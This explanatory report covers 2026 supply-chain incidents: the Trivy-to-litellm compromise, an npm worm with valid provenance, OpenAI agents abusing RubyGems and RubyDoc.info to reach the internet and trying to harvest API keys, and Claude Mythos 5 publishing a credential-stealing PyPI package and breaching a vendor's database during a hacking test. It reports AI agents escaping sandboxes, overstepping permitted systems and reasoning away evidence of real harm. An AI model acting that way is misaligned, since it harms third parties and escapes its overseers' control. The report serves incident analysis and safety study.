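The attackers used the stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions of litellm directly to PyPI, starting at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. They bypassed the project's build process and did not need to change its source code, so a developer who read the code on GitHub would have found nothing malicious.

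The chain therefore had four stages. The attackers tampered with a scanner, projects ran it to check their own code, the scanner took a publishing key from at least one of them, and the key put malware on the machines of people who may never have heard of Trivy. Each stage had its own exposure window:

| Compromised software | Exposure window | Source |
|---|---|---|
| trivy-action | 11 hours 57 minutes | Aqua Security |
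| setup-trivy | 4 hours 1 minute | Aqua Security |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 3 hours 20 minutes | Aqua Security |
| litellm | 2 hours 32 minutes | PyPI |
| telnyx | 3 hours 42 minutes | PyPI |

LiteLLM gives a much shorter time for its own package, about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and breaks the time down into stages. LiteLLM itself advises anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC without choosing a version to check their systems.

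According to PyPI, 1 hour 19 minutes passed before the first report of the malicious litellm versions, and another 1 hour 12 minutes before the quarantine. If downloads came at a steady rate, about 62,000 of the 119,000 happened before the first report, so even an instant response to that report could not have prevented about half of them.

For telnyx, the first report took 1 hour 45 minutes and the quarantine another 1 hour 57 minutes. This quarantine was automatic, but it took longer after the first report than litellm's did. An automatic quarantine can't happen until there are enough reports, and litellm had received 13. More people may notice when something is wrong with a popular package.

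Callum McMahon, one of those who reported the malware in litellm, used the AI model Claude to confirm the finding. Claude downloaded a fresh copy of the package in an isolated container, found the malicious startup file and suggested whom to contact at PyPI (Willison, 2026, *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*).

LiteLLM's official container image did not contain the malware because it listed exact versions of its dependencies. People who had never chosen to install litellm could still get the malware, because tools for building AI agents and similar software install litellm as a dependency.

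litellm was compromised again seven months later. Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* reports that a malicious version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI and container registries on 21 October 2026. It ran whenever Python started and stole credentials, including the AI service keys that litellm stores.

### Why a security tool is a good carrier

Few people are suspicious of a scanner that they installed to make their software safer, though they might study an unknown package for days before using it. Any change to the code can introduce a flaw, so the usual advice is to scan every change automatically, which gives a tampered scanner another chance to run each time.

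The scanner's place in the build matters as much as its reputation. Developers often run it in the same job that builds or publishes the software, where it can reach the job's secrets, even though scanning for known flaws doesn't require a publishing key. Because thousands of projects run the scanner alongside such keys, it is an especially attractive target for attackers who want them.

Trivy is one of several checking tools that have carried attacks. The attack on tj-actions came through SpotBugs and reviewdog, which also check code. Aqua Security reports that Wiz researchers found a parallel compromise of the GitHub action for KICS, which scans cloud server configurations for mistakes.

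The 10,000 workflows did not necessarily all leak their secrets. In the tj-actions attack, about 4 percent of the repositories that referred to the action leaked theirs. The share for Trivy could be higher, because its main action stayed malicious for nearly 12 hours, or lower if many projects scan only when someone changes the code. The share may matter little, because the key from a single project, litellm, was enough to cause well over 100,000 downloads of malware.

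Attackers also used the stolen credentials on other registries. In March, Aqua warned its users that attackers were already using stolen npm tokens to spread malware through npm packages.

### hackerbot-claw

AI may have played a part in the first break-in at Trivy. The security advisory *Trivy GitHub Actions Supply Chain Compromise* dates it to 28 February 2026 and calls it AI-assisted. An AI-driven bot called hackerbot-claw attacked CI workflows on GitHub that month, and the break-in at Trivy also came through a CI workflow. This is weak evidence of a connection, however, and Aqua Security's timeline mentions only "attackers" who exploited a misconfiguration.

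It is also unclear who ran the bot. The March malware contained the name TeamPCP, a group that other researchers had linked to data theft and ransomware on cloud servers. Aqua thinks the attribution is plausible, partly because the malware resembles the group's earlier tools, but warns that someone else could have inserted the name. Aqua treats the February theft and the March tampering as stages of one attack, so the same group may have carried out both. But the name comes from the March malware, so it doesn't show who was behind the February theft, or whether a person chose the targets and left only the technical work to an AI.

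The uncertainty has limited importance for defenders, because a CI server that runs strangers' code with valuable tokens within reach is exposed to both human attackers and AI agents. Trivy had the same kind of weakness that people had already exploited at SpotBugs and PostHog. An AI agent could make such attacks more frequent, though, since it can examine many public workflows.

### A worm with valid provenance, August 2026

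Some registries let publishers attach a provenance attestation to a package, a signed record of which source code and build system produced it. PyPI points out that users can check attestations to see whether a release came from the project's usual publishing process. This can expose attacks like the one on litellm in March, when malicious versions were published outside that process. The check couldn't have helped at the time because litellm and telnyx adopted Trusted Publishers, the system that provides these records, only after the attack.

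In August 2026, a worm got past this kind of check in a compromised release of @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen, an npm package that generates code for web applications. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* reports that the release had valid npm provenance. The worm had three ways of starting during installation. Once running, it stole cloud credentials and republished itself.

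A malicious package can have a valid attestation without anyone forging a signature. If an attacker gets harmful code into a project's repository or takes control of the build, the build system will produce the package and accurately record that it did so. An installer that accepted every package with a valid attestation would therefore have accepted this one. The record can still help investigators because it shows which repository and build to examine.

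The worm could also spread to RubyGems and PyPI, whereas the 2025 versions had spread themselves only through npm. A build server that publishes software in several languages may hold a key for each registry, so one infection there can put malware on all of them. Each registry then has to find and quarantine its own copies, and a copy that survives on one can steal the credentials needed to publish on the others again.

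## May and June 2026: OpenAI's agents publish to RubyGems

In May 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI published more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems. The documentation site RubyDoc.info ran the agents' code and gave it internet access, and RubyGems then stored the documents that the code retrieved. Few people seem to have installed the packages, whereas the npm worms spread when people or build servers installed infected ones.

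RubyGems thought the flood of packages was a deliberate attack and closed sign-ups for four days. The agents' role became public only in September, when Kitts and colleagues published their report.

### The flood of packages

Most of the dates below come from Kitts and colleagues, who reconstructed them from the packages.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 May | An agent uploads the earliest package that the researchers attribute to OpenAI |
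| 8 May | The first package with "oai" in its name appears |
| 11–12 May | Agents upload more than 2,000 packages |
| 12 May | RubyGems closes sign-ups |
| 13 May | RubyGems says the flood has stopped and that it has removed more than 500 packages |
| 16 May | RubyGems reopens sign-ups |
| 26–27 May | Agents upload five more packages |
| 18 June | Agents upload another 83 |
| 11 September | The researchers publish their report, and OpenAI confirms that its agents used RubyGems |

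According to *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, by the security company Mend.io, the company's monitoring system flagged more than 120 suspicious packages on 11 May, six days after the first upload. Maciej Mensfeld, who works at Mend.io and is also on the RubyGems security team, confirmed that they were malicious and then removed them.

Mensfeld then looked into how one publisher could upload so much so quickly, and found a flaw in how RubyGems handled accounts. This may be the one Kitts and colleagues describe, which let the agents skip email confirmation for new accounts. Mensfeld wrote a fix for this flaw and a related one, but the agents created thousands more accounts before RubyGems could deploy the fix. RubyGems closed sign-ups to stop them. SecurityWeek reported the next day that sign-ups would stay closed until RubyGems had tightened its limits on new accounts and turned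 on a firewall.

The sources disagree about how many packages were involved. RubyGems gave an early figure of more than 500, Kitts and colleagues counted more than 2,000, and Mend.io reported tens of thousands. The researchers worked from packages that were still publicly available, so they may have missed some that RubyGems deleted. Mend.io wrote its account while sign-ups were still closed, and its figure could be a rough estimate. If it is right, the researchers have examined only a small share of the packages. Mend.io says many of the packages were empty, so the ones they didn't examine may not have contained much.

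### How RubyDoc.info ran the agents' code

Ruby programmers often document a package by writing comments in its code, which RubyDoc.info turns into web pages using a tool called YARD. A package's YARD settings file, .yardopts, can tell the tool to load Ruby scripts from the package. Programmers can use these scripts to customise their documentation, but a script can also open network connections or start other programs if the machine allows it. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) explains that the agents exploited YARD's ability to load scripts.

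*AI agents attacked RubyGems, and nobody noticed for months* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Aaron Patterson, a core contributor to Ruby, examined the code and confirmed that it worked this way. Heaton adds that publishing a package was enough to get the code to run. Nobody had to install anything, though an agent may have had to request the package's page, because RubyDoc.info generates some manuals only when a visitor asks for them.

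The agents used this access to collect documents from British local councils. Socket, which named the campaign GemStuffer in May, found scripts that visited the public websites where the London boroughs of Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark publish their meeting calendars, agendas and committee pages. The scripts packed this material into new gems and published them on RubyGems using API keys, which are passwords that let a program act for an account.

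Together, the findings of Socket and of Kitts and colleagues suggest that an agent got hold of a council page in five steps:

1. The agent uploads a gem that contains a script and a settings file telling YARD to load it.
2. RubyDoc.info fetches the gem and starts to build its manual, so YARD runs the script.
3. The script requests the council page over RubyDoc.info's internet connection.
4. The script packs the page into a new gem and publishes it, using an API key that the agent wrote into the code.
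5. The agent downloads the new gem from RubyGems and reads the page.

The last step is an inference, but it would explain why the scripts published pages that anyone could already read on the councils' websites.

The agents probably couldn't open the websites themselves, which would have been much simpler. OpenAI later said that the agents had used RubyGems to access the internet, which suggests that they could reach the registry but not most other sites. AI companies have a reason to set up test environments this way, since many programming tasks require packages and few require the whole internet. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of another restricted environment and into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI found that they had escaped through a flaw in Artifactory, the proxy meant to give them controlled access to packages.

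The package names suggest that the agents found their method by trial and error. Five of the names listed by Kitts and colleagues begin with "chatoaitest", followed by git, hg, svn, bzr or fossil, which are programs for managing versions of code. Each name ends in a number that looks like a timestamp. If the numbers are timestamps, an agent generated all five names within 33 seconds early on 12 May. All five programs can fetch files from a web address, so the agent may have been checking which worked on RubyDoc.info's machine.

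The agents also tried to store data in RubyGems' webhooks, according to Kitts and colleagues. A webhook is an automatic message that a service sends to an address the user chooses when something happens, such as when a new version is released.

### How many machines ran the packages

The researchers identify only RubyDoc.info's servers as having run the agents' code. In The Hacker News' *GemStuffer Abuses 150+ RubyGems to Exfiltrate Scraped U.K. Council Portal Data* (2026), Socket says that many of the packages it studied had few or no downloads, and that the packages did not seem designed to infect large numbers of developers. People were unlikely to install them by accident, because a name like oaifetchgemugkejy is hard to type by mistake.

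Some malware scanners may also have run the packages. Mend.io reports that some of them contacted British government websites when installed, which is the kind of behaviour a scanner can detect by running a package. A scanner with unrestricted internet access could have fetched a council page and published it on the agents' behalf. No source reports that this happened or estimates how many scanners ran the code.

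These packages therefore probably had a tiny reach compared with litellm's malicious versions in March. Automation instead gave the agents resources. An agent that could do little more than upload a file to a registry got an internet-connected computer from RubyDoc.info and free storage from RubyGems. It could repeat this as often as it chose, because both services handled each new package without human approval.

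Socket considered whether the campaign might be a test of a worm, since the scripts kept publishing new packages. Unlike Shai-Hulud, however, the scripts left existing packages alone, and the new ones were full of council pages. The campaign mostly harmed the registry and its staff.

### The attempt to steal API keys

Some of the packages could have done far more damage. Kitts and colleagues found that the agents tried to steal other users' API keys through a flaw in RubyGems that nobody had yet reported. *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026) dates the attempt to 12 May. The researchers don't know whether it succeeded.

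It is also unclear what use the agents had for the keys. The agents could create accounts with their own keys, although RubyGems closed sign-ups that same day.

RubyGems' *Security advisory* (2026) explains the flaw. When someone signed in with an old version of the gem command, RubyGems created a new API key and sent it back through a content delivery network, a set of servers around the world that keep copies of web pages so that they load faster. These servers should never have kept replies containing keys, but when a reply was compressed, as it was by default for Ruby's own software, RubyGems left out the instruction marking it as private. A server could then keep the reply for up to an hour and give the same key to the next person who signed in through it.

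Anyone could exploit this without an account by repeatedly requesting the sign-in address and collecting whatever key the nearest server held. The flaw may have existed since October 2016. A simple test with a common command-line tool would not have revealed it, because that tool doesn't request compressed replies by default.

Each key covered every gem its owner maintained and remained valid until the owner deleted it. Unless the owner had turned on a second login factor for API requests, a thief could release new versions of those gems, withdraw existing versions or add another owner. The thief could not alter a version that was already public. With a key to a popular gem, an agent could have sent code to all the machines that install the gem's newest version, as the attackers did with litellm.

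RubyGems learned of the flaw from Luke Marshall of Truffle Security, who reported it on 6 July. It fixed the flaw on 9 July, about eight weeks after the agents' attempt. Two weeks later it revoked every key of the affected type and told the public.

RubyGems checked its access logs and found no sign that anyone had used one of these keys maliciously. This is reassuring but limited evidence about May, because the logs cover only a recent period and RubyGems doesn't say whether they go back that far. They also record anything done with a stolen key under its owner's name, so only an unfamiliar internet address or program would reveal the misuse. An agent could also have collected a key without using it, and RubyGems' own servers would have no record of that because the copy came from the delivery network.

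### How responders explained the packages in May

The people handling the flood had good reason to suspect human attackers. Someone was using an unknown flaw to create thousands of accounts, and some packages contained code for attacking RubyGems. The maintainers called the flood a DDoS attack (an attempt to overwhelm a service with traffic). Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* presented it as an attack on the people who run the registry.

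The council pages were harder to explain. Mend.io suggested that the requests to government websites could be reconnaissance, preparation for a later attack or a diversion. It argued that so many packages doing the same thing could not be opportunism, and concluded, "Someone planned this." Socket was more cautious. Besides a worm test, it considered spam, a deliberate test of how easily people could abuse the registry, and an automated scraper using RubyGems as storage. The last explanation was close to the truth, although Socket didn't know that AI agents were behind the packages.

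Hive Pro's *Malicious Ruby Gems Fuel GemStuffer Data Theft Campaign* treated the pages as stolen government data. It also said the attackers probably used several API keys so the theft could continue if RubyGems revoked some. Many agents may instead have been working on similar tasks, each with its own account and key.

This misunderstanding made the responders' work harder. Willison quotes a 12 May message in which Mensfeld wrote that the team had been dealing with the attack for hours. Analysts at several companies spent time looking for a motive behind the theft of public documents. That same week, according to Mend.io, another Shai-Hulud campaign compromised 172 packages on npm and PyPI. Programmers who wanted to open a RubyGems account had to wait four days.

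RubyGems would probably have needed to close sign-ups even if it had known who was responsible, because the account flaw was real and the packages kept coming. But it could have asked OpenAI to stop the agents and explain what they had tried. OpenAI's records might have led RubyGems to the API key flaw in May. Mend.io had noticed that some of the packages seemed to be probing RubyGems for weaknesses, but those clues weren't enough to reveal the key flaw, which stayed open until Marshall reported it.

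The packages also entered the public record as ordinary malware. OSV's *MAL-2026-8187* (2026) listed oaifetchgemugkejy as malicious on 7 July, two months before the researchers linked packages like it to OpenAI.

### How researchers traced the packages to OpenAI

Kitts and colleagues credit Jonas Wiedermann-Möller with first discovering that AI agents had probably uploaded packages to RubyGems. The most visible clue was the packages' names, hundreds of which contained "oai", an abbreviation of OpenAI. Fifteen packages listed "oai" as their author, and another listed a contact address beginning with "openai". The researchers also ran some packages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and it rated them as entirely AI-generated.

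These clues are suggestive but not conclusive. Anyone can put "oai" in a package name, and a person who wanted to flood RubyGems could have asked a language model to write the code. Stronger evidence came from another incident that the same researchers had reported a week earlier.

In May, AI agents took over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that they left roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents had to look up information on the web within a time limit, and they used the wiki to ask each other for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions. OpenAI acknowledged them as "our agents" in a statement that appears in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

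The agents on RubyGems behaved much like the wiki agents. According to researchers quoted by The Hacker News, the June packages requested 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. The May packages requested different files of a similar kind, mostly British council documents. The wiki agents had also made heavy use of r.jina.ai, a service that converts web pages into plain text, and 1,397 packages mentioned it. Willison finds this overlap the most convincing part of the evidence. It is strongest for the June packages, because two unrelated groups would be unlikely to want the same 49 files, whereas anyone can use r.jina.ai.

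On the day the report appeared, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet for "benign tasks" and to retrieve public information, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026). The company said this seemed to have happened during a training run. Agents of this kind usually do office work such as writing reports or filling in spreadsheets.

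The task may well have been harmless, since the council documents were public, but the method was harmful. OpenAI didn't address the attempt to steal API keys in its statement, and said it was still investigating. It also didn't say how many of the packages came from its agents, so the difference between the researchers' count and Mend.io's remains unexplained.

The researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told the community it was responsible. Willison sees two possible reasons, both bad. Either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own records after the wiki and Hugging Face incidents, or it knew and chose not to contact RubyGems. The second would resemble its handling of the wiki incident. Engadget cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had known about that incident for weeks and kept quiet about it while dealing with criticism over Hugging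 Face.

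## July 2026: malware scanners run a package made by Claude Mythos 5

Researchers had to work out what OpenAI's agents did on RubyGems from the packages they left behind. A smaller incident two months later is much better documented, because Anthropic later released a complete record of the agent's actions and written reasoning. On 18 July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package called mlflow-ui to PyPI. It was available for about 18 minutes and ran on 15 outside machines.

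### A hacking exercise with an open internet connection

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Another company, Irregular, built the exercise Mythos 5 was attempting. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, explains that the instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The instructions set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. As is usual in such tests, the model ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's released products.

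A longer account, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), followed on 9 September. It numbers the model's actions from 0 to 1,881:

| Actions | What the model did |
|---|---|
| 30 | Reached the real internet with credentials it found in the exercise |
| 60–69 | Decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI |
| 85–300 | Tried many email providers to get a PyPI account |
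| 300–560 | Looked for a phone number and briefly for money |
| 1395–1450 | Published the package, which outside machines installed |
| 1456–1560 | Collected credentials and used them on a real company |
| 1685–1881 | Worked on a second malicious package |

The model got the idea for the package from a fictional company's setup instructions for new developers, which were in a document inside the exercise. The instructions told developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. The model had noticed that its own machine and the exercise's other machines could reach the same public websites, so it planned to register the missing name. This technique is a case of dependency confusion, which Birsan had tested on real companies in 2020. Anthropic isn't sure whether the exercise's designers intended this solution, but considers it plausible.

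### The search for an account

The model settled on its plan by action 69 but published nothing until about action 1395, roughly 70 percent of the session later. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and the email providers it tried required a phone number. It couldn't find a free phone number service, so it looked for money to pay for one. It tried to use credentials for online payment processors and searched for cryptocurrency. It also entered a test card number on a Stripe checkout page that it took for a simulation.

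None of this worked, but the model eventually found a free, disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked, which was all it needed to register. Anthropic says each run it investigated involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the obstacles to opening an account probably delayed the model by at least several hours.

Early on, at action 81, the model had considered that the internet might be real, writing that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a genuine attack, and that this was "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed this concern because it didn't recognise the genuine organisations that had issued the websites' security certificates, and because it took the 2026 date on the systems as a sign that someone had staged them.

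Anthropic thinks a human participant who had to go to such lengths would probably have realised that this was no longer just an exercise.

### What the package did

OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026) is the public record of the package and lists versions 2.7.1, 2.7.2 and 2.7.3. The package posed as part of MLflow, a popular tool for managing machine learning projects. Its listed author was "MLflow Community" and it linked to MLflow's real GitHub page, but it did nothing useful.

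The harmful code ran during installation and whenever a program imported the package. It copied the machine's name, its list of running programs, the contents of several folders and all of its environment variables, which are settings where programs often keep passwords and keys. It also checked which internal services the machine could reach. It sent the results to webhook.site, a public service that records any data sent to a given address.

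The code then downloaded a second program from the same service and ran it. This program searched for database credentials, copied database files and tried to guess the passwords of other databases it could reach. It was not part of the package, so a scanner that only read the uploaded files could have detected the instruction to download it but not what it did. The agent could also have replaced the program at any time without publishing a new version of the package.

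Anthropic later restarted the model from action 81 and questioned it about the plan. The model estimated a 1 to 2 percent chance that its target was real. It said that its code would only gather information and that it would stop if it met identity checks that looked genuine. In the original run, however, it spent hundreds of actions trying to get past sign-up checks and published a package that stole credentials.

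### The 18 minutes on PyPI

PyPI's journal of uploads and removals gives the time when the model created the project, and OSV's record adds several others. All are in UTC on 18 July, a Saturday:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:27:28 | The model creates the mlflow-ui project |
| 11:43:51 | A researcher known as kam193 reports the package, according to OSV |
| By about 11:45 | PyPI quarantines the package |
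| 12:22 | The database behind OSV imports the researcher's report |
| Before about 12:27 | PyPI removes the package |

The journalist Hakan (2026) looked up the package in the journal and reported in his newsletter, *Edition 14*, that an account named skydev-mirror-7719 had created the project and that PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes.

Anthropic gives longer times. In July it said the package was online for roughly an hour. Its September account first said PyPI removed the package after about 90 minutes, but the company corrected this the next day to less than an hour. Removal after about an hour is compatible with an exposure window of about 18 minutes, because PyPI can quarantine a project before deleting it. The window for litellm in March was more than two and a half hours. Unless some of the 15 hosts used a mirror, they all fetched the package made by Claude Mythos 5 within its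 18-minute window.

OSV's *MAL-2026-11202*, the record of another malicious package, identifies the researcher kam193 as Kamil Mańkowski. In September, Hakan wrote a story for the Austrian newspaper Der Standard about how a man from Vienna stopped the malware. *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026), a short item in the Austrian newspaper Heute, says a cybersecurity expert from Vienna discovered the malware and warned others about it. Both articles are probably about Mańkowski.

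In July, however, Anthropic credited the removal to PyPI's own security systems. This is consistent with the Austrian accounts, since PyPI's automatic quarantine acts on reports from trusted researchers. Mańkowski's report came less than two minutes before the latest time Hakan gives for the quarantine, so the report probably helped trigger it. Others may have reported the package too.

Heute claimed in its headline that the man from Vienna prevented a "digital inferno". This is an exaggeration if the package had reached only scanners, though some people could have installed it if it had stayed available longer. Its name looks like a genuine part of MLflow, whose real package had 778,243 downloads through pip that day.

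### How outsiders identified the package

Anthropic did not name the package in July. In early September, someone known as Boyd, a member of the online group Swarmchasers, suggested that it was mlflow-ui. He told Hakan that he had found it with the help of AI. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, who had been the first to link the RubyGems packages to AI agents, founded the group.

Hakan checked the idea against two details in Anthropic's July account, and both matched: the package was online only briefly and had few downloads. On 9 September, the day of Anthropic's second account, OSV's record gained a sentence stating that Anthropic's AI agent had made the package in a wrongly configured test environment.

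For more than seven weeks before then, the record had described mlflow-ui as ordinary malware. Amazon's security service Inspector added its own analysis on 28 July, ten days after the quarantine, describing a package that impersonated MLflow to steal data. The analysis was accurate, but nothing in the code showed that an AI agent had written it or that the target was fictional.

### 15 hosts or 19 downloads

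Anthropic says the package ran on 15 hosts. Hakan searched a public database of PyPI statistics and found 19 downloads through pip on 18 July. Both figures can be right, because download counts include repeated downloads and machines that never ran the package. The malware may also have run on a machine that blocked its outgoing connection, in which case the model would have received nothing from it.

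The pip figure can also miss hosts, because a scanner can download a file directly from PyPI and install it from its own disk. The figure of 15 is therefore a better measure of the package's reach. It is probably a minimum, because Anthropic worked from the record of what the model did and received, which would not show a host that sent nothing back.

### Why Anthropic believes all 15 were security vendors

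In September, Anthropic said it believed that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors, which were looking for new packages and installing them in isolated environments to check them. In July, it had identified only one of the systems as a malware scanner and had not said what the other 14 were, so readers could reasonably have assumed that most belonged to ordinary programmers or companies.

If this is correct, the package is known to have reached only automated defences. There is no sign that any programmer or build server installed it by mistake, or that the model's intended target, the fictional company's machine, installed it at all.

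Anthropic has not published its evidence for each host, and its wording leaves room for error. Klein and Kotler found in 2017 that a scanner's internet address can look like a home connection, so it can be hard to identify a machine's owner. But the circumstances support Anthropic's conclusion. The package was minutes old, had no users, and nobody had advertised it, but PyPI's feeds had announced it to every company that watches them. Fifteen programmers are unlikely to have mistyped the same name within 18 minutes on a Saturday.

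Fewer than 15 companies may have been involved, because one vendor could have used several machines, or several vendors could have relied on the same outside service.

Automation also stopped the package. The feeds that brought it to the scanners made it visible to researchers, and PyPI could quarantine it without waiting for a staff member. Without automatic scanning, the package might not have run on any outside machines in its first 18 minutes, but it would probably have stayed on PyPI for much longer. Running the package may also have helped researchers understand it. Mańkowski's description covers the second program, which a person or scanner could see only by downloading it separately or letting the package run.

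### One vendor's credentials

One vendor's scanner sent the model working credentials while installing the package. In July, Anthropic suggested that this scanner had treated PyPI packages as safe to install. The model had no information about the vendor when it uploaded the package. Over about 100 actions, the model collected and used credentials, and gained access to the vendor's live database.

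An excerpt from the model's reasoning shows part of how it did this. The model installed a database library from the real PyPI, which it called the simulation's package index, and prepared to connect to an Atlas cluster. Atlas is a cloud service for MongoDB databases, so the vendor's database was probably hosted there. Anthropic doesn't say what information the database held or how much of it the model read.

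Nor has Anthropic named the vendor. It is not StepSecurity, according to Sharma, who says Anthropic confirmed this to the company in writing.

Through the 15th host, the model reached a production system that had never installed the package. The package also reached 14 other hosts, but Anthropic doesn't report that the model broke into anything through them. The upload had no particular target, but the leak led the model to attack one company and work directly on that company's systems.

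PyPI's quarantine blocked new installations but couldn't cancel the credentials the agent already had. Someone at the vendor would have had to notice the theft and replace them.

Anthropic took several days to find out what had happened. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own hacking tests on 23 July. It stopped all such tests that day and identified three incidents on 24 July. On 27 July, nine days after the upload, it tried to notify the three organisations whose systems its models had entered. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. It was still trying to contact the third on 30 July. The security vendor may have been any of the three.

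### How the model interpreted the scanners

When someone installed the package, the agent received data from the installation. An attacker who registers an unused name might normally wait hours or days for a victim, but the agent received its first data within minutes. It also published all three versions before the quarantine, so it may have been revising the package as the data came in.

The installations were strong evidence that the model was using the real internet. Unknown machines with working credentials had downloaded the package from PyPI, and the exercise had no obvious reason to include them. At action 1447 the model identified some of them as infrastructure for analysing new PyPI packages, but it took this for a realistic feature of the simulation. Anthropic says the model treated the scanners as scripted actors in the exercise.

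The scanners therefore encouraged the attack by showing the model that the package worked and, in one case, by giving it something new to attack. The model was looking for credentials that would lead it to the flag, so credentials from a supposed actor in the exercise would have looked like progress.

By this point, the model was also unlikely to reconsider. Anthropic replayed the run up to many different points and asked the model at each one whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the package, the model said they might in up to 88 percent of its answers. That share fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. It rose to about 40 percent after action 1690, when the system had replaced the model's earlier history with a summary for the second time. The model still prepared another package, and the session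 ended only when it timed out.

### Anthropic's change of diagnosis

In July, Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the model's behaviour was not the main problem. It argued that the model had been wrongly told it had no internet access, and so believed that everything it found was simulated.

By 31 August, Anthropic had partly changed its mind. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blamed poor operational security, but added two problems in the models themselves, which the September account calls biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action, and recklessness means continuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed.

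The clearest test of biased reasoning used the tool outputs the model had received during the run. Anthropic showed each one separately to a fresh copy of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be real. During the run, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only three cases, or about 1 percent. In 72 percent it described the output as part of the simulation, and in 27 percent it didn't address the question.

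The model could therefore recognise the evidence but did not do so in context. Two differences may explain part of the gap. The original instructions falsely said there was no internet access, and a copy that sees only one output doesn't have that information. The copies were also answering a direct question, while the model's original remarks were unprompted. Neither difference explains why the model kept returning to the simulation theory after doubting it, or why it never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

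Anthropic also tested whether better evidence would have changed the model's behaviour. It replayed the episode from just before the model committed to the package, adding signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate details. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. However, the model still acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent of replays, whether the added evidence suggested a real system, a fake one or neither.

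Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet and not a replica made a large difference. When a tool's output included this statement, the model never continued with the upload as planned, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it. This is the best evidence that the model wasn't simply indifferent to harming real systems.

Anthropic also tested reminders about which systems the model was allowed to access. A reminder immediately before the next action stopped the model in 90 percent of replays, but one placed three turns earlier stopped it in only 40 percent. The company suspects that the model continues a course of action largely because it has already started.

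It is less clear whether the model was being dishonest. It admitted possible harm in 27 percent of its answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note the operators wouldn't read, compared with 13 percent otherwise. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In 19 percent of the actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the tool's descriptions suggested the surroundings were real. But the tool can invent things, and Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. Anthropic found no sign that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, and says the model never tried to hide what it had done.

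The July diagnosis was partly right. Anthropic still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet. The cause makes little practical difference to the companies whose scanners ran the package, because the code stole credentials regardless of what the model believed.

### Tests of newer models

Anthropic then checked whether its newer models would behave the same way. In one test, it placed several models at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to uploading the package and let each take the next step. Mythos 5 held back in about 23 percent of replays, Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 85 percent and Claude Opus 5 in all of them. A single step is weak evidence of how a model would behave over many hours, especially when the model is continuing another model's work.

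Anthropic therefore also built a simulated exercise that had no solution within the permitted systems. It counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package, faking an identity or breaking into an outside system. Over 150 runs, the results were:

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful act |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
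| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |

The two newest models did much better than Mythos 5, but no better than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Mythos 5 seems to be an outlier, so these results are not evidence of steady improvement from one model to the next.

In every harmful run Anthropic reviewed, the model treated something about the situation as fake. In 24 percent of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the computers were real but decided the people or programs it met were bots or actors. It made a similar mistake with the scanners in July.

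Anthropic urges caution about the exact rates. An AI auditor ran the exercise and tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the figures. The company doesn't know how often models face impossible tasks like this one in ordinary use. A basic weakness of the simulations is that a model is correct when it calls its surroundings fake. Other AI models graded most of the results, and Anthropic could not check all of them by hand. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than individual percentages.

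Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic released the other version, partly because employees found it more usable. It now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

### Changes to Anthropic's testing

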